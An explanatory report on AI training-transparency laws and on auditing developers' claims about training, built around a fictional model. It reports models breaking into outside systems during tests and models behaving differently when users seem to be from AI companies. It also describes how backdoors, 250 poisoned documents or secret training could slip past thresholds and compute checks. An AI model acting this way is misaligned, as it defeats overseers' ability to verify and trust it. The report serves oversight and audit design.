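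Developers of open models must still publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its template as a common minimum baseline. Developers name large public datasets and the most heavily used websites, and say whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. They give the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the middle of which covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Larch-1B's 100 billion tokens would fall in that range, as would a dataset 50 times as large.

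When the original provider later changes a model, it must update its documentation. If it trains the model on new data, it must also revise the public summary within six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone else who fine-tunes the model usually takes on no duties unless the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. A company could add a backdoor with an afternoon of fine-tuning, which would be far below that limit.

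These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Its November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk AI systems. A provider that knowingly or carelessly gives the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a serious threat to a large company only if officials can find out that the information is wrong.

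### California and New York

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires the developer of a publicly available generative AI system to post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets that addresses twelve topics (quoted in Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). These include the sources, the collection dates, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026).

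AB 2013 also requires developers to post documentation before releasing a substantial modification, according to the official digest in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Retraining and fine-tuning count as substantial if they materially change what the system does or how well it works. The law sets no penalty, so California would have to enforce it through other laws, most likely its general law against unfair business practices.

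These summaries give authors limited help. A summary may give an illustrator a dataset and a collection period to check, but California's law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, requires almost nothing about training, and a model card can satisfy it without describing data, code or configuration. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists what a developer must publish with each new or substantially modified model: a website, a means of contact, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

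New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with nearly the same list. Governor Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature then aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the act, and large developers can already register, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Illinois has passed a comparable law that adds yearly outside audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

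The California and New York laws forbid materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about their own safety frameworks. A company that falsely claimed to have removed texts on making pathogens from its training data would probably break the law, because the claim is about managing catastrophic risk. A false statement about the learning rate would not break it. Neither law covers statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, so an employee who copied the wrong settings by mistake would be protected.

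The fines apply only to large developers. California's go up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a limit of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also charges $1,000 a day for false information in a company's registration, but the registration covers owners, addresses and contacts, not models.

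| Rule | Required statements about training | Who can read them | Records the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Methods, key design choices, data, computing power | Authorities, on request | Under the code, each version for ten years |
| EU public summary | Types and main sources of data, with a rough size | Everyone | None specified |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of the datasets | Everyone | None specified |
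| California SB 53 | None | Not applicable | Any redacted passages, for five years |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Not applicable | Any redacted passages, for five years |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 50 times the number used to pre-train K2-Horizon's largest model. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the laws don't say whether it includes training steps that the developer later rolled back. A company just above the limit might get below it by leaving those steps out of its count.

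The company itself first calculates whether its model is covered. California's legislature seems to have recognized this as a problem, since it requires a state agency to recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements, so it could in principle request more information about training without a new law.

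### Which documents would mention the edit

Larch-1B is too small for most of these rules. Its training took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, while the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only above 10²³. AB 2013 has no such threshold, so it would probably apply if Californians could use the model. To compare the rules, suppose they all covered Larch-1B. The engineer cut the learning rate at step 40,000, but the card gives only the original rate.

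| Document | Must it mention the edit? | Is it accurate without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | No | No, the stated rate is wrong for 60,000 steps |
| EU technical documentation | Probably not | Yes, if it describes only the general method |
| EU public summary | No | Yes |
| AB 2013 summary | No | Yes |
| SB 53 or RAISE report | No | Yes |

The EU documentation is the only doubtful case. A regulator could argue that cutting the learning rate to a third was a key design choice, but a developer could reasonably answer that such adjustments are routine. 400 words would also leave little room to mention it.

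The rules would expose some other omissions. If the developer had started from OLMo 2 1B, the form in the EU code would require it to name that model. If it had added a large collection of novels halfway through training, the data summaries should include them. But if 250 poisoned web pages came from a source the developer had already listed, every summary would still be correct.

The model card is the only inaccurate document in the table, and no law required the developer to include a learning rate. If the developer had written "trained with Adam at a suitable learning rate", the card would have been true but too vague to be useful. Penalties for false statements can therefore encourage developers to write vague ones unless the law also requires specific facts.

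### How much detail to require

Companies mainly object that more detail would reveal trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and arguing that the company's datasets are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI relies on constitutional protections, including those for speech and property (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*).

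A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend California's AI disclosure law. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28. In a filing covered by Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, California argues that transparency serves "an important governmental interest". A lawyer quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* objects to letting companies decide what the public learns about their systems.

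The secrecy argument is stronger for some details than for others. A competitor could learn a lot from an exact data mix or a learning-rate schedule that took months of experiments to find, but little from the number of restarts. Some companies also seem able to tolerate the present law, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

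Detailed disclosure also takes work, since an expert could need weeks to turn a log like Meta's for OPT-175B into a reliable list of changes. Most of that work disappears if the training software records its settings at every launch. Small developers would still need someone to check the records before publishing them, and a legal duty to make the records complete would make checking harder.

Disclosures can also be falsely precise. In 2024, AI21 Labs put the carbon emissions from its training at between 2 and 300 tonnes. A form with room for only one number would have hidden that uncertainty. Exact settings can also mislead, because readers tend to trust a card that gives a learning rate to two digits, even if somebody copied the number from the wrong run.

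But nobody can test a vague statement. A developer who reports using "a mix of public and licensed data" could have trained on almost any large collection of text. Even if a former employee later produced the true file list, it might not contradict that description. A verifier can at least disprove a specific statement that is wrong. Replaying one late training step, for example, would reveal the mistake on Larch-1B's card.

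The EU has adopted confidential disclosure as a compromise for technical documentation. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favor this approach, which it considers insufficient for public trust. For example, an author with a copyright claim can't ask to see what the AI Office has on file.

Lawmakers could also require developers to publish a cryptographic commitment to each detailed record and give the record itself only to a regulator or a court. This would cost very little and reveal no settings. If Larch-1B's developer had published a digest of the settings at each launch, mixing in the same secret value each time, readers without access to the files would have seen that something changed at step 40,000 and could have asked what it was.

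## How an auditor can test a statement about training

A regulator who receives a developer's confidential file has to trust its contents until somebody checks them. An auditor can check the file by comparing it with the logs and checkpoints, questioning the engineers, and looking at records that the developer didn't write. Financial auditors have long checked company accounts in similar ways, and much of their method also works for auditing training.

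### From the files to the report

Suppose a bank wants to use Larch-1B, a fictional model, and hires an auditor to check the signed statement about how the model was trained. The statement describes one unbroken run with a single configuration.

1. The auditor computes the digests of the released files and writes them into the contract, along with the exact statement under test. Otherwise the developer could update the model during the audit, and the report would cover files that nobody uses.
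2. The auditor asks for the run's records: the code, the settings at every launch, the data and their order, the checkpoints, and the experiment tracker's logs.
3. The auditor checks whether the records are complete, starting from a source outside the training team. The cluster's job list for March 2 to 5 contains two jobs, but the developer has supplied settings for only one. The missing settings turn out to have a learning rate a third as high.
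4. The auditor draws random segments from both jobs, replays them with the settings each job used, and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints.
5. The auditor reports the digests, the statement, the tests and their results, and how much confidence these justify. Here the report would say that the stated learning rate is wrong for the last 60,000 steps.

Financial auditors test records in two directions. To check whether recorded sales took place, they pick entries in the accounts and look for the delivery notes. To find missing sales, they pick delivery notes and look for the entries. Replay works only in the first direction, because it starts from recorded segments. It might miss an earlier, unrecorded job that produced Larch-1B's supposedly random starting weights. That job might appear in the cluster's job list, the storage system's access logs, a cloud company's bill or a data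 supplier's invoices. The bill and the invoices are stronger evidence, because other companies hold them.

The auditor also needs to talk to the engineers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). An engineer could explain in a minute why Larch-1B's run stopped at step 40,000, while working it out from the logs might take days.

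### Reasonable and limited assurance

Financial auditors offer two main levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, though a skilled forger can still deceive them. They then state that, in their opinion, the accounts are fair in all material respects. For limited assurance, they mostly ask questions and check whether the figures are plausible, then state only that they found nothing to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. Listed companies usually need reasonable assurance for their annual accounts, while limited assurance is common for half-year or quarterly figures. If a client withholds important evidence, the auditor can qualify the opinion or refuse to give one.

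For Larch-1B, limited assurance might rest on interviews, a reading of the logs, and a check that the processor time fits the number of tokens. Reasonable assurance would require replay as well. If 5 percent of the segments were false, the chance that 59 random ones would all match is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

After 59 segments match, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the run is false. With segments of 100 steps, this would take around three hours on the original eight processors. Lowering the limit from 5 percent to 1 percent would require more than four times as many segments.

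Both levels depend on what counts as material, meaning serious enough to change a reader's decision. Size is a useful guide in company accounts, where an auditor can usually ignore small errors, but it can mislead in training. A wrong learning rate in 5 percent of the run would matter to almost no one, but 250 poisoned documents in a single segment could make the model useless to a bank. The same 59 matches could therefore justify reasonable assurance about the learning rate and almost none about backdoors. The auditor and the bank have to agree on which statement matters before the work begins.

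### Evidence for common statements

The table lists the cheapest evidence that would support five common statements about training.

| Statement | Cheapest supporting evidence | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| "We used this version of the code" | A digest of the code, logged by the training software at every launch, and a few replayed steps from each job | The steps that nobody replayed |
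| "We trained only on this data" | A dataset digest published before training, storage logs, and replayed segments | The other segments, and the data behind the starting weights |
| "We trained on none of this data" | All the evidence for "only this data", plus a search of the dataset | The same gaps, plus reworded copies and text by other models that had learned from the data |
| "We used this much computing power" | Processor-hours from a bill or job list, multiplied by the measured speed | Work on other clusters, and the use of any unexplained hours |
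| "We did no fine-tuning afterwards" | A digest of the released file that matches the run's last checkpoint, logged when the run ended | That the recorded run produced that checkpoint |

Statements that something did not happen in training are usually the hardest to support. An auditor can show that Larch-1B trained on a certain book by finding one batch that contains it, but showing that it didn't requires every batch and good reason to believe that none is missing, since a single unlisted job could make the statement false.

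The statement about fine-tuning is an exception because the developer can rephrase it as a claim about something that exists, namely that the released file is identical to a particular checkpoint. The statement about the book can't be rephrased this way. The auditor also has to decide what counts as the book, since a search for exact passages would miss a translation or a detailed summary. Even the developer may not know whether the book's content reached the training data. Most of K2-Horizon's fine-tuning examples, for instance, came from models, and its developers could hardly know everything those models had been trained on.

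Anthropic's 2026 search for security incidents shows how easily a record can be incomplete. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. It is much better evidence than the first scan, but the filter could have missed a case that left none of the usual signs.

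### A compute check on Open-1B

Comparing a run's declared training with its processor time is a quick test for completeness, and Open-1B's published figures are detailed enough for one. By the usual estimate, the declared training needed

6 × 1.61 billion parameters × 400 billion tokens = 3.9 × 10²¹ operations

Donaghy and colleagues report 27.8 days of active training on 48 H100s, at about 5 percent of a nominal peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. In that time the processors could have performed

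48 × 27.8 × 86,400 × 0.05 × 10¹⁵ = 5.8 × 10²¹ operations

That is 50% more than the declared training needed, and the difference would be enough to train on almost 200 billion more tokens.

Two details explain nearly all of the gap, so an auditor who stopped here would raise a false alarm. The 5 percent figure leaves out the digests, which slowed the released run by about 22 percent. The factor of six is also approximate. The usual estimate gives 9.7 billion operations per token, but the published speeds imply about 11.2 billion, probably because the estimate leaves out some of the work in the attention layers.

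The auditor can avoid both problems by using the measured speed in tokens. With digests on, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens a second. Over the whole run, that makes

169,400 × 27.8 × 86,400 = 407 billion tokens

This is 7 billion tokens more than declared, a margin of less than 2 percent. A similar calculation from the published step times gives a margin of roughly 10 billion. Steps that Gensyn repeated after restarts could account for nearly 3 billion. The speed also comes from a test of only 30 steps, and a 1 percent error in that speed would change the result by 4 billion tokens. The figures are therefore consistent with no undeclared training.

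But the margin could hide more than 7 billion tokens, because a dishonest trainer would have no reason to use the slow, reproducible software for secret training. That software would take about 11 hours to process 7 billion tokens, and the ordinary PyTorch version could have processed 46 billion in the same time. The run also took 29.5 calendar days, including 1.7 days when training was officially stopped and the cluster could have processed another 170 billion tokens. An auditor would need the cluster's job list for those days to rule this out. Secret training that changed Open-1B's weights would also leave a step that nobody could replay.

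Documents in Open-1B's dataset average 1,356 tokens, so the cluster could train on 250 poisoned documents in two seconds, which is far too short a time for this check to detect.

### Who has to hire an auditor

Three US states passed laws on AI audits in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on some of the bills. Only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits. Developers of the most powerful models must hire an independent auditor every year, and the law sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 tasks a state commission with recommending how to license auditors, so legislators there could consider a bill in early 2027.

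SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Under its four layers of oversight, the companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have independent board members oversee everyone involved (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

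In December the companies agreed that by December 31 each will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

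### Policies, test results or training records

None of these rules clearly gives an auditor the records needed to test a training claim. The Illinois law has rules on access, but it mainly concerns the developer's framework for preventing catastrophic harm, and an auditor could check whether the company follows that framework without opening a training log. The accord comes closer because it covers monitoring during training, and an auditor checking whether the monitoring worked would have good reason to ask for logs. But the auditor would still be judging the company's controls, which could be excellent even if the model card gave the wrong learning rate.

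Anthropic has promised more than the rules require. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access so they could help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge and objects that Anthropic could withdraw the access at any time. A law could fix this by specifying which records developers must keep and show.

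Training records are also useful for a technical reason, which is that test results may depend on who is asking. Krywko reports that an August study by the research nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The models' behavior changed, although the effects were small on average. Their answers tended to be more cautious with users who appeared to work at AI companies. A model may therefore behave better for an auditor than for a customer. A training log whose digest was published during the run does not change depending on who examines it.

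### Who counts as independent

The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. An evaluator could help design a company's controls, accept a narrow scope, and then issue a favorable report that a customer might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and could gain business from stricter rules on qualifications. The objection still seems right, and critics who don't run large audit firms raise similar ones.

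Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that having evaluators work inside AI companies was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges notes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. But the people who know most about training large models have mostly worked with or near the few companies that do it, so a strict rule against such ties could exclude many of the best-qualified auditors.

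An auditor can show that a stated dataset or learning rate is wrong without first agreeing with the developer on how to measure danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. This is a strong objection to auditing statements such as "the risk is low", but it applies much less to claims about training.

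### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outside judgment can depend on evidence the public doesn't see. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about overall risk while relying too much on the monitoring.

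Outside evidence can also make a judgment more favorable. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, it found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because there were no public reports that the model had automated any key field.

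Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review relatively lightweight and say they worked only from the internal report, so it wasn't an audit of training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues over about four pages that the company's training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment. Reviewers with only the report could judge the reasoning, but they had no logs or checkpoints to show whether the training had gone as described. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions and METR says its conclusions were unaffected.

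METR had more access, including to extensive private data, for a November review of another part of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any important finding depended on the redacted parts. With the same right, Larch-1B's auditor could tell the bank that the developer had withheld the settings of a second job, even if the settings stayed secret.
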